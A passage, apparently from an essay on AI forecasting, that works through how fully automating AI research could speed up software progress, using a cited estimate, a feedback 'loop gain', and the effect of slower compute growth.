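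The worked example happens to require a software speedup of almost exactly 3.3. If Davidson is right, AI would have to do all of the research just to replace a doubling from RL.

His figure is also a lasting speed, unlike the starting speeds in the first table, because it comes from two effects that continue after automation. First, the research workforce grows faster, because automated researchers become more numerous and more capable as compute grows, while human staff grow only as fast as companies can hire. Second, better software makes automated researchers better, and they then improve the software further.

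Suppose labour and experiment compute have equal weights and used to grow at the same rate. If automation doubles the growth rate of research labour, total research effort grows 1.5 times as fast. With a loop gain of 0.5, feedback doubles that, and software progress becomes 3 times as fast.

With partial automation, both effects are weaker. People still have to do some of the tasks, so total research labour can't grow as fast as the number of AI researchers, and the loop gain estimated for mid-2026 was well below 0.5.

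The calculator also assumes that compute grows at a constant rate. Automation makes this assumption more important because, once AI does all the research, the growth of the workforce also depends on chips. In the example above, halving the growth rate of compute would cut the software speedup from 3 to 1.5, which is too little to make up for the lost gains from RL.
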